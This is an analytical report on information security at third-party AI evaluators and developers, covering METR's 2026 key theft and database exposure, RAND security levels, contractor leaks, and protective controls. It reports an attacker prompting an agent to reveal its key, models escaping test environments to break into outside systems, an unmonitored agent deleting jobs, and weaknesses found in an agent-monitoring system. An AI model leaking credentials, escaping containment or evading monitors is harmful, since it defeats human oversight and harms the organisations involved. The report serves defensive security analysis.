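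METR's strictest security level covers unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it prompts or read its answers, and METR makes a secret copy of its testing code for each evaluation, which only that team can open. An intruder who took over the account of a researcher on another project would get into METR's systems but would not reach the model. These restrictions also limit what a dishonest employee could take.

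In an organisation of 30 people, a few leaders and engineers probably need access to many projects, so a competent spy would look for them first. METR gives its administrators' accounts extra protection through a Google programme for people at high risk of attack.

METR also bars staff from using private knowledge when they comment on a developer, and warns them that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. It logs and reviews slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. This should make staff more willing to report a mistake while there is still time to limit the damage.

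### Technical defences

METR's login system accepts only FIDO2, a standard that uses a device or physical key to prove the user's identity and does not work on imitation websites. This requirement would probably have defeated the fake sign-in page that hackers used against American AI policy experts in 2026.

Hackers could still try to infect a researcher's laptop and use a session already open on it. METR makes this harder by allowing only approved programs and browser extensions on its computers, and by restricting most services to devices it has approved. It also encrypts some sensitive files so that only authorised computers can read them. Somebody who broke into Google's servers, as Chinese hackers did with Microsoft's email service in 2023, would get unreadable copies of those files.

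To reach a model, a researcher must connect through METR's private network and then through a proxy that checks permission for every request. This is a good design because METR can control access at one point, but it protects only the keys that staff keep behind the proxy.

METR collects activity records from most of its systems in one place, where software checks them for signs of a stolen account or an unusual download. The software can prompt an employee to confirm a new login, and it escalates any alert left unresolved after 12 hours. Constant human monitoring would be faster but would require five people, about a sixth of METR's 2025 staff.

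### What the auditors checked

METR has also had an outside firm examine its security under SOC 2, a scheme American accountants developed for companies that handle other people's data. METR's report is Type 1, which covers whether security controls are well designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* contains an opinion from the audit firm Insight Assurance on METR's controls as they stood on 1 August 2025. The firm, which signed the opinion on 16 December, found the controls suitably designed to meet METR's security commitments, provided that they operated effectively.

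The audit covered METR's main evaluation platform, but not the Amazon data centres that host it or the developer sandboxes where staff try out software. The platform was built around Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Sharing software saves a small organisation a lot of work and means more people look for flaws in the code. But a hacker who found a serious flaw in Inspect before anyone else might be able to use it against both METR and AISI.

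METR promised the auditors that it would install critical security updates within three days and others within seven, close a departing employee's accounts within three days, and review everybody's access each quarter. These are respectable targets for a small non-profit, but three days is still a long time to leave a known flaw open when attackers use AI to search for it, or to leave a former employee's account active.

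The audit report lists staff in research, engineering, policy and operations, but no separate security team. Engineers watched over the systems alongside their other work. METR brought in outside security experts but hired a security lead only after the 2026 attacks.

### The key stolen in March 2026

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made it reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. AI had written most of the code for the control page, which mistakenly let everyone in when the login check failed. The page stayed open to the public for several days.

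The attack required no advanced hacking. METR suspects that the attacker searched public records of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. Once inside the computer, the attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal its access key, then installed another key to get back in later.

The attacker used the key for three weeks, and METR did not notice the traffic among its own large tests. Its staff were also used to seeing strange error messages when they tested unreleased models, and not all of them could see on the usage dashboard which requests the developer had refused for exceeding the limit. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and it could not set a spending limit on that key.

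Attackers stole a METR API key and used $600,000 in AI credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that this figure was the credits' commercial value and not a direct loss, although ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* makes it sound as if METR had to pay for them.

The stolen key belonged to METR's general account for public models, and the researcher had no access to unreleased models or developers' confidential information. The thief therefore got a large amount of model access that anybody could buy. The theft could have been far worse if the key had worked for an unreleased model or one without safeguards, because the thief would have had three weeks with a system that the public could not use.

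METR's internal barriers did not prevent a researcher's careless mistake, but they helped limit the damage. The stolen key restricted what the thief could reach, but not how much the thief could use.

The computer involved in the incident belonged to the researcher and was not part of the evaluation platform that Insight Assurance had examined. METR could therefore have followed every audited procedure and still lost the key.

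### The May campaign and the exposed database

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. METR then saw the hackers make heavy use of AI agents to probe its public systems for weaknesses. They tried passwords on its login services, attempted to get access tokens, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent deceptive messages to staff.

At about the same time, METR also accidentally left open a way to query the database behind its public website of test transcripts. The queries were supposed to return only public material, but a bug could have let a skilled visitor read unpublished evaluation data.

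That database should not have held any data from unreleased models or the other restricted systems that METR treats as sensitive, but staff had put some there by accident. METR's barriers work only if staff put each piece of information on the correct side.

An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had already tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or read anything private. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them without triggering any error messages.

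Even so, METR was lucky that the hackers did not try the entry point again. It took the entry point offline when it first responded to the campaign, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug.

After the tip-off, METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. This was drastic but sensible, because nobody yet knew how far the hackers had got.

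### Who the attackers were

METR did not identify the attackers in either incident or connect the March thief with the May group, which seemed to be after money. Neither incident is evidence of state hacking. Some states do steal for money, but that is far from enough to link any of them to the attacks on METR.

The incidents suggest that METR is better at limiting intruders' access than at detecting them. It took three weeks to notice the March theft, and in May it learned of the campaign from a tip and of the database bug from an outside researcher. State hackers who wanted documents would try to attract much less attention than a thief using $600,000 worth of AI.

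The evidence that no secrets leaked comes mainly from METR. Its security consultant, Calif, confirmed METR's findings on the March theft and made its own assessment of the damage. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request. The account still describes METR's mistakes in embarrassing detail, which makes it more credible.

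### What METR changed

After the March theft, METR revoked the researcher's access, wiped the laptop, replaced every key on the cloud computer and told the developer. It also clarified its rules on keeping METR's keys or data on personal equipment. Researchers now have to pass a security review before they put an application on the internet. METR has also added spending alerts to keys where it can.

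In response to the May incident, METR moved its public websites to a separate environment, so that a mistake on one of them can't expose internal data. This is probably the most useful change because it doesn't depend on researchers always being careful. METR also shut down old systems it no longer needed, made its credentials expire sooner and began logging more database activity.

By the end of July, METR had hired the security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. It had set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys, which would have been the best chance of catching the March thief early. It was still building other systems to detect abnormal behaviour. A Type 2 audit would let its partners see whether the new measures work in daily use.

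### What other evaluators disclose

SecureBio has published the principles it follows when it tests models for biological dangers. They cover its independence in detail but not how it protects its computers, accounts or stored documents. It may have excellent defences and prefer not to describe them, since a public list of security products can help an attacker prepare.

SecureBio has sensitive material to protect. It asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training, and its recent work includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also keeps some test questions entirely private and regularly runs models on them to check whether the results on its other questions are still reliable.

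METR, a non-profit, relies on donations, so it does not depend on the companies for money, though it does depend on their free credits. SecureBio, also a non-profit, asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and does other tests for free. It discloses this arrangement in its public reports.

Apollo Research has written about resources mainly as a condition for good testing. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that new promises of access to AI companies may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources. Extra money could also improve security, but only if evaluators spent it on that.

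Irregular is a security company, so it should find it easier than most evaluators to recruit people who know how attackers work. Such expertise helps but does not guarantee security, as the 2024 break-in at CISA, the American cyber defence agency, showed. METR has published a detailed list of its mistakes, but it would be unfair to rank Apollo or Irregular below METR for that reason.

Transluce, a smaller non-profit evaluator, publishes a policy on its independence from developers, but the existence of this policy does not show how secure Transluce is against hackers. Its *Governance* page describes its work on standards for outside testing, including as founder and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators.

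The Decoder reported that AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to support 14 staff. An organisation of that size would almost certainly have to hire an outside company to monitor its systems around the clock, and that company would need some access to them.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable" and notes that many assessors are small. Security needs steady funding because somebody has to install updates and read alerts every week, including between projects. A one-off grant can pay for a good system, but two years later there may be nobody maintaining it.

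### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and comes with a checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. SecureBio, which helped write it, groups its requirements under five headings and explains how it meets each one:

| Heading | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions close to the one the public will get, and says publicly if its access was too limited |
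| Conflicts of interest | Refuses payment that depends on the results, and lets no developer control its work |
| Autonomy | Chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions |
| Transparency | Discloses its results, the tests it ran and the access it had |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, but does not let developers hide bad results |

The last heading in AEF-1 covers what an evaluator should leave out of a published report, not how to store the full version, although it sounds as if it concerns security. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on "independence, access, and transparency". The standard therefore appears to set no rules for logins, encryption, monitoring or reporting a break-in. An evaluator could apparently meet all its conditions while keeping a developer's documents on a badly protected laptop.

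This limit is reasonable because AEF-1 is meant to make evaluations independent, but it means that compliance does not show that an evaluator is secure. Developers may well set security conditions in their private contracts. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, describes its members' practices for outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose". Private conditions can protect the developer that sets them, but other developers and the public learn little from them about how secure an evaluator is.

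AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have some bearing on security because people and owners can carry secrets between companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these rules have large gaps. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a company or are discussing a job at one. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer on simultaneous employment was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

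Job talks between evaluators and developers are not evidence of espionage, but they do make a hacker's fake job offer easier to believe.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in it but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which Anthropic had invested in the year before, would work as an assessor inside OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or receives anything from it. Still, a developer deciding whether to share its training methods would want to know who else might influence the people reading them.

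The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter published in September 2026, called for much deeper access. Over 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every leading AI company to take in outside evaluators and give them the same access as its own "highly privileged employees", including to relevant data, internal tools and physical spaces. None of the letter's five conditions requires the evaluators to meet a security standard, though the signatories acknowledge that the list is incomplete.

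Working inside a developer could reduce one risk, because evaluators could read documents on the developer's systems instead of taking copies away. But it would also make each evaluator's account about as valuable to a spy as a senior employee's, and the evaluator might work for a non-profit that hired its first security lead only this year.

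## How AI developers and their other suppliers compare

Leading AI developers probably have better security than most testing bodies, and they can assign far more people to it. But none of them can reliably keep out a determined state, and they let many outsiders besides testers use their models. In April 2026, a group from an online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the help of an ordinary contractor.

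### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating a developer's defences comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then set out the defences a company would need against each group.

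| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, commercial security software, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A restricted software interface to the weights, a programme for detecting disloyal staff, two independent layers of security |
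| SL4 | Leading state hackers on most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on most of their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The top states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but they give top priority to only a handful. In 2024 RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, because several of the necessary measures did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements.

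RAND offers the levels as guidance and does not certify anyone, so describing a company as "at SL3" is usually a matter of opinion. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include. They disagreed much more about state hackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

The levels also cover only the theft of weights, which testing bodies rarely hold. A leading model takes up terabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers or slow them down, but these precautions do little to stop somebody copying a two-page description of a training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such knowledge is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. RAND therefore proposes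 a separate set of five levels for research secrets. A developer that protects its weights extremely well may guard its research documents no better than a careful tester would.

Two of the 38 attack routes in RAND's original list fit testers quite well: looking for a less secure copy of sensitive data, and going to a vendor that has the information. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers' security to match the company's own. By that rule, a developer at SL3 should not send its secrets to a tester at SL2.

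### The level developers have reached

Leading developers are at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of companies' internal models. They have also adopted a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on some of its systems. The essay relies on what companies have published, and it found less detail about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Google DeepMind has claimed less, saying that it has put in place the SL2 protections its own safety policy recommends.

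Anthropic has been unusually open about its limits. Its security standard covers criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state hackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, says Anthropic wrote in August that no leading developer, itself included, could stop such attackers. Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the standard in May 2025. Yet its current policy recommends the SL4 security level for the industry and says companies should guard against insiders, including the chief executive, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

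The August document also lists ten controls on the weights. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. These are serious measures, but Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten in the public version. Outsiders can see what kind of defences Anthropic has but can't judge how well they work.

Some developers may fall short of much simpler rules. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet SL2.

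Public figures for developers' security budgets are scarce. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the best indication of what a developer can do. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to improve its defences, partly because Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company stopped developing most new features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, five times as many people as METR employed in August 2025. The teams reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

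Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so it can presumably afford any security product on sale. No testing body could match its resources. But Anthropic would find it harder to accept security measures that slow its research. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts argued most about those likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The April effort also had a large gap. Anthropic admitted that it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had protected its own systems but paid too little attention to the outside computers where other people ran its models.

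Developers face some formal security expectations that testers do not. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to "adequate cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). AEF-1, the main standard for independent evaluators, appears to have no equivalent.

No testing body seems to have a public rating on RAND's scale. METR's login devices and its rewards for reporting bugs are both SL2 measures. But RAND stresses that a company at SL2 should have no blind spots, and METR found several in 2026. A fair guess is that METR is close to SL2, about one level below the leading developers. There is too little public information to guess AISI's level.

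The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters a lot against criminals but less against a major state, which could probably get past either if it tried hard enough. The state would still have a reason to prefer attacking the tester. When hackers use a previously unknown software flaw, they risk revealing it to defenders, who can then fix it. Against a tester, they might need only a convincing email and could save their best tools for other targets.

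### Leaks through researchers and contractors

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the closest of these cases to a leak from a tester. The model spread online after Meta sent it to approved researchers, and RAND counts this among the one or two known cases in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. But Meta had given the researchers the weights themselves, and developers rarely give testers the weights today. The leak is a good argument against distributing copies, but it is poor evidence about testers who connect to a model on the developer's servers.

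Unauthorized users got access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had meant to limit the model to a few companies that would use it to find and fix flaws in their software.

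Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and used that access. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models. So a theft from one supplier helped people misuse their access through another. The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

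No one has reported that a testing body was involved in either the Mercor theft or the Mythos access. But the forum's members were able to use a model that was unavailable to the public, which is much the same thing a thief would hope to get from a tester.

In August, Anthropic described what may be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, whose workers write and rate training examples, had exploited a flaw in a platform to get an access key. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took model weights or customer data. The month and the contractors fit the earlier reports, but The Next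 Web does not connect the two.

The number of contractors is more worrying than this one incident. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly let about 50,000 people working for outside vendors use its models without the biological filters. The same setting turned off the record of what the filters would have caught, so nobody noticed for eleven months. The vendors vetted these workers, but Anthropic conceded that somebody planning an attack could probably have been hired. A state could also have gained access this way, without hacking anyone. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and found no clear misuse.

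By comparison, METR's 30 staff and AISI's technical team of just over 100 are a tiny group. They see more sensitive material than most data labellers, who have no reason to receive a developer's training methods or a list of weaknesses in its safeguards. A spy could more easily get a job at a labelling company but would usually learn more at a tester.

Attackers can also reach a model through the developer's business customers. About 40 companies received Mythos Preview at first, and David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Lindner also thought that if a random online forum could get in, China must have done so already, but offered no evidence for that. The reasoning about the number of people with access is still sound, and six testers add little exposure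 when a developer also shares the model with 40 large companies.

### Failures inside developers

Developers have also lost information with no supplier involved. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private details of its technology, the sort of secret that keeps its value. In March 2026, Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos Preview too early through a badly configured publishing system. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists all three lapses and treats the two at Anthropic as a sign of weak basic security.

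Developers can be as slow as testers to notice trouble. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave AI agents an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company found out from the damage, which a spy who only copied files would not have caused.

During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Axios reported that the models acted autonomously. They had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed test environment, according to Anthropic's summary of what OpenAI disclosed. Neither account mentions an outside tester or a contractor. No spy was involved, so the incident is weak evidence about OpenAI's defences against foreign hackers. It does show that a company with far more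 money than AISI can lose control of a dangerous test, as AISI did about a week later.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without their safeguards against hacking, in a third party's test environment where somebody had mistakenly left an internet connection open. But Anthropic had missed the problem too. The earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company published by US Rep. Casar's office.

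Nobody has publicly blamed a state for any of these failures, and Anthropic appears in so many of them partly because it publishes so much about its mistakes. The failures still show that security problems can start with developers and their contractors as well as with outside evaluators. The Mythos access came through ordinary contractors, the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own models, and an outside evaluation was at fault in the cases Anthropic reported on 30 July.

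### Where a breach is likeliest, and where it costs most

Hackers will probably get into testers more often than into developers. Testers are small, so one distracted engineer can leave a security flaw that nobody else notices. They work with several developers at once and constantly set up new accounts, experiments and connections. They also cannot reassign 150 people when they discover a problem.

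However, a developer has many more employees whom attackers could deceive and many more systems to maintain. It spreads its computing over several providers, some more secure than others, and keeps adding new ones. It also attracts more attackers because what it has is widely known, so better defences do not guarantee fewer break-ins.

Even if testers get hacked more often, the developer could lose more through its own systems. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has secrets worth 100 and a 5% chance each year that hackers break in and steal them all. It works with six testers, each of which holds secrets worth 3 and has a 10% yearly chance of a break-in. Suppose also that a break-in at one organisation doesn't change the chance of a break-in at another.

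Each of the six testers has a 90% chance of getting through the year without a breach, so the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. That leaves a 47% chance that hackers break into at least one tester, compared with 5% for the developer, so the next breach is more likely to happen at a tester.

Comparing expected losses gives a different result. Expected loss is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage it would do, or the average yearly loss over a long period. Each tester's expected loss is 10% of 3, or 0.3, for a total of 1.8 across all six. The developer's is 5% of 100, or 5. The developer's own systems account for almost three times as much expected loss as the six testers combined, although a breach there is much rarer.

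The two losses are equal when each tester holds secrets worth about 8.3, since six times 10% of 8.3 is about 5. The testers together account for the larger loss once each holds more than about a twelfth of what the developer has.

The same calculation applies to ordinary contractors. If a developer has ten vendors, each with a 20% chance of a break-in over a year and holdings worth only 1, the chance of at least one breach that year is 89%. The expected loss is 2, slightly more than through the testers, and a developer that worried only about testers would miss it.

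Hackers care about effort as well as value. If the percentages are the chance that one serious attempt succeeds, an attempt on a tester yields 0.3 on average and an attempt on the developer yields 5. The developer is then the better target unless attacking it takes about 17 times as much work. That is quite possible if the tester would fall for a fake login page while breaking into the developer would take a team of specialists a year. But RAND points out that major states reuse their hacking tools across many operations, so each additional attack takes them much less work than it would take a newcomer.

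### How shared suppliers and deeper access change the result

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. Each row below changes one thing in the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Chance of a breach at one or more testers | Expected loss through testers | Expected loss through the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 47% | 1.8 | 5 |
| About half of each tester's risk comes from one shared supplier | 31% | 1.8 | 5 |
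| All six testers get deeper access, and each holds 10 | 47% | 6 | 5 |
| One tester gets much deeper access and holds 40 | 47% | 5.5 | 5 |
| One tester breach in 20 also gives hackers everything the developer has | 47% | 4.8 | 5 |
| Hackers who break into the developer get only a fifth of its secrets | 47% | 1.8 | 1 |

Suppose all six testers use the same email provider or testing software, and hackers have a 5% chance each year of breaking into all of them through it. Each tester's total risk is still 10%, so the expected loss does not change. But breaches now tend to happen together, so fewer years have at least one breach, and the chance of losing all six testers' secrets in the same year rises from one in a million to about 5%.

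That would be especially bad if the stolen pieces were worth more together than separately. For example, one tester might know a model's weaknesses in biology and another might know how its safeguards work. But if all six held the same secrets, a thief would gain nothing from a second copy, and the expected loss in the original example would fall from 1.8 to about 1.4.

Some suppliers serve both AI developers and testers. Microsoft could be one, through the email service that hackers breached in 2023, exposing the US Commerce Secretary's emails. Hackers who breach a shared supplier may get the developer's secrets directly, in which case the testers' copies add little further risk.

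Deeper access makes a larger difference to the expected loss. In the example, giving one tester secrets worth 40 does almost as much harm as giving secrets worth 10 to all six testers. The typical tester therefore matters less than the one with the most access. A body such as AISI, which receives details of safeguards that others do not, could account for most of the risk by itself and would need correspondingly better protection than the rest.

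The most doubtful assumption in the original example is that hackers who break into the developer take everything. A large company divides its systems, and an intruder who reads one team's messages may never reach the weights. The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging system was a partial theft of this kind. If a typical break-in yielded only a fifth of the developer's secrets, the expected loss from the developer would fall to 1, and the testers would be the larger risk. Small testers may have fewer internal barriers, so a thief could take a larger share of what they hold, though METR's barriers did limit the damage in March.

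Hackers can also reach the developer through a tester. They might use a tester's email account to deceive the developer's engineers, as the Mythos group used what hackers had learned from Mercor. In the example, the testers overtake the developer if this works in slightly more than one in 19 tester breaches, but nobody knows the real rate.

Some evaluators now learn things that would help with such an attack. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new ones. Anthropic has fixed only some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses out of its public report to keep them away from search engines and training data. If METR kept its notes, a hacker who stole them could use them to run agents inside Anthropic without being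 detected.

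## Protecting testers without weakening the tests

Developers and testing bodies can make a break-in much less rewarding, but nearly every precaution leaves the tester with less time, fewer tools or less independence. Using short-lived keys and deleting data promptly takes little effort and does little harm to a test. Stronger precautions usually move the work to someone else's computers, where the tester has less control.

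### Keys that expire

A developer can issue a key that works only for one model, one team and a set period. Hurel and colleagues also recommend connections that allow only the agreed kind of test. These limits protect access to the model, and a stolen key stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

The thief who took METR's key in March 2026 ran up about $200,000 worth of model usage a week for three weeks. If the key had expired after seven days, the thief might have got only a third as much. But the thief had also left a way back into the researcher's computer and could have returned for the next key.

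Expiring access requires testers to do little more than renew keys and occasionally restart an interrupted run. A very narrow connection is a bigger problem, because a tester who finds something unexpected has to ask for permission to follow it up, which reveals to the developer what the tester is looking for.

Expiring keys do nothing for the answers, documents and emails already on the tester's computers.

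### Less data for less time

A tester can keep those files from being stolen by not collecting them or by deleting them early. If it finishes one test a month and keeps the files for three years, a thief can find material from 36 tests at once. Keeping them for only three months reduces that to three tests.

Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to ask only for the access a test needs, and developers to make it technically difficult to extract more. They also want rules on how testers store and send transcripts, and contracts that require testers to destroy data.

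Deletion makes findings harder to check. Once a tester has lost access to an unreleased model, the transcripts may be the only evidence of what it did. Without them, a developer could dispute a result that nobody can reproduce, and the tester could not redo its analysis if it later found a mistake. A government institute may also have a legal duty to keep records. A sensible compromise is to keep the final report and a small sample of transcripts, and to store the rest encrypted and offline until a fixed date.

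Files from the current test remain exposed, and they are usually the most valuable. Deletion also has to cover backups and inboxes, where people tend to forget old attachments.

### Working on the developer's premises or systems

A tester who reads a developer's documents on the developer's computers takes away only notes and memories. This protects descriptions of training methods and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors work on site or use monitored laptops from the developer. The developer could show its most sensitive material to only part of the team, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement.

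Charnock and colleagues add document review rooms, escorts and staff screening, which they say other industries use routinely. They cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, among other bodies. Hackers read that regulator's email for well over a year, and a document review room cannot protect what reviewers later write to each other.

Testers don't always have to travel, since a developer can also offer white-box access through an API.

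The developer has to provide staff and space, and the tester may have to put its private questions and software on the developer's machines. Developer-issued laptops also have drawbacks, since an evaluator that works with five developers could end up with five laptops, each monitored by a different company.

### Clean rooms and locked-down computers

Companies considering a merger also need to examine secrets they may have no right to use if the deal fails. They use clean rooms, which are isolated rooms or computer systems for reading sensitive files, and clean teams, whose members read the files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest both as models for AI audits.

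Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. A clean team rule could keep a researcher who had just read OpenAI's training documents from moving straight to a test of Google's next model.

A locked-down computer runs only approved programs, has no ordinary email or wireless connection, and records which files people open. A spy with a researcher's email password would find none of the protected files in the inbox. But the findings are exposed again when somebody takes them elsewhere to write the report.

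Clean rooms slow the work down, and dividing secrets between teams can hide a danger. One researcher might know that a model can plan a harmful experiment, and another that its filter misses requests in a certain language. Neither would realize that someone might get such a plan by asking in that language. Somebody therefore has to see all the findings, which makes that person the obvious target for a spy.

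Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors an AI-written summary or analysis of information that is too sensitive to share. The documents would stay where they are, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, which might come from a model built by the company under audit.

### Secure hardware enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's processor, designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing inside. In a test, the developer would supply its model and the tester its questions, both encrypted. The enclave would first prove to both sides which program it was running. If it was the program they had agreed on, each side would release its decryption key. The program would then put the questions to the model and output only the agreed results.

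This could protect the weights from the tester and the private questions from the developer, while none of the simpler arrangements does both. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried it using OpenMined's software on Nvidia H100 chips, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The technology is not ready for routine tests of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues note that it probably has to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. It also requires all parties to be online at the same time.

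Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions better than open-ended work. An expert who chooses each question after reading the last answer needs to see a lot of output, and each extra output is another chance for secrets to leak. An agent that needs internet access is even harder to isolate. The results, the staff and the decryption keys also remain outside the enclave, where hackers can target them.

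### Classified government facilities

A classified network protects private test questions and national security findings well, but running the tests there may require installing a copy of the model.

It also limits who can do the work. Evaluators would need clearance, and Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the material. Most independent evaluators could not take part or check the result.

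A disloyal employee with clearance is still a danger. The findings also have to leave the network in some form, because a developer's engineers can't fix a weakness unless someone is allowed to describe it to them.

### RUSI's controls and who is responsible

Hurel and colleagues accompany their Access–Risk Matrix with a list of controls, meaning protective measures. Technical controls are built into computer systems, procedural ones govern how people work, and contractual ones go into the agreement between developer and evaluator. These are the main ones:

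| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves for weights; hidden marks that identify a model's outputs | Session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments; connections limited to the agreed test | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting answers to train another model |
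| Jailbreak | Isolated retraining | Time limits on attempts to defeat safeguards | Rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Weaponisation | Access according to clearance or purpose | Vetting of testers | Deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Software that blocks leaks | Training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware login keys; minimum permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches; security assessment before access |
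| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular access checks; leaving procedures | End dates; a search for dormant accounts |

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control. Developers and evaluators share all the contractual controls and all the procedural ones except the entry for capability reconstruction, which is assigned to developers alone. Nothing is assigned to evaluators alone, although the summary says that responsibility may fall to developers, evaluators or both.

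This division works for the developer's servers but not for the tester's systems. A developer can require hardware keys for its API, but it can't require them for METR's email or stop a METR researcher from leaving a personal cloud computer open to the internet, so testers have to take sole responsibility for some technical controls too.

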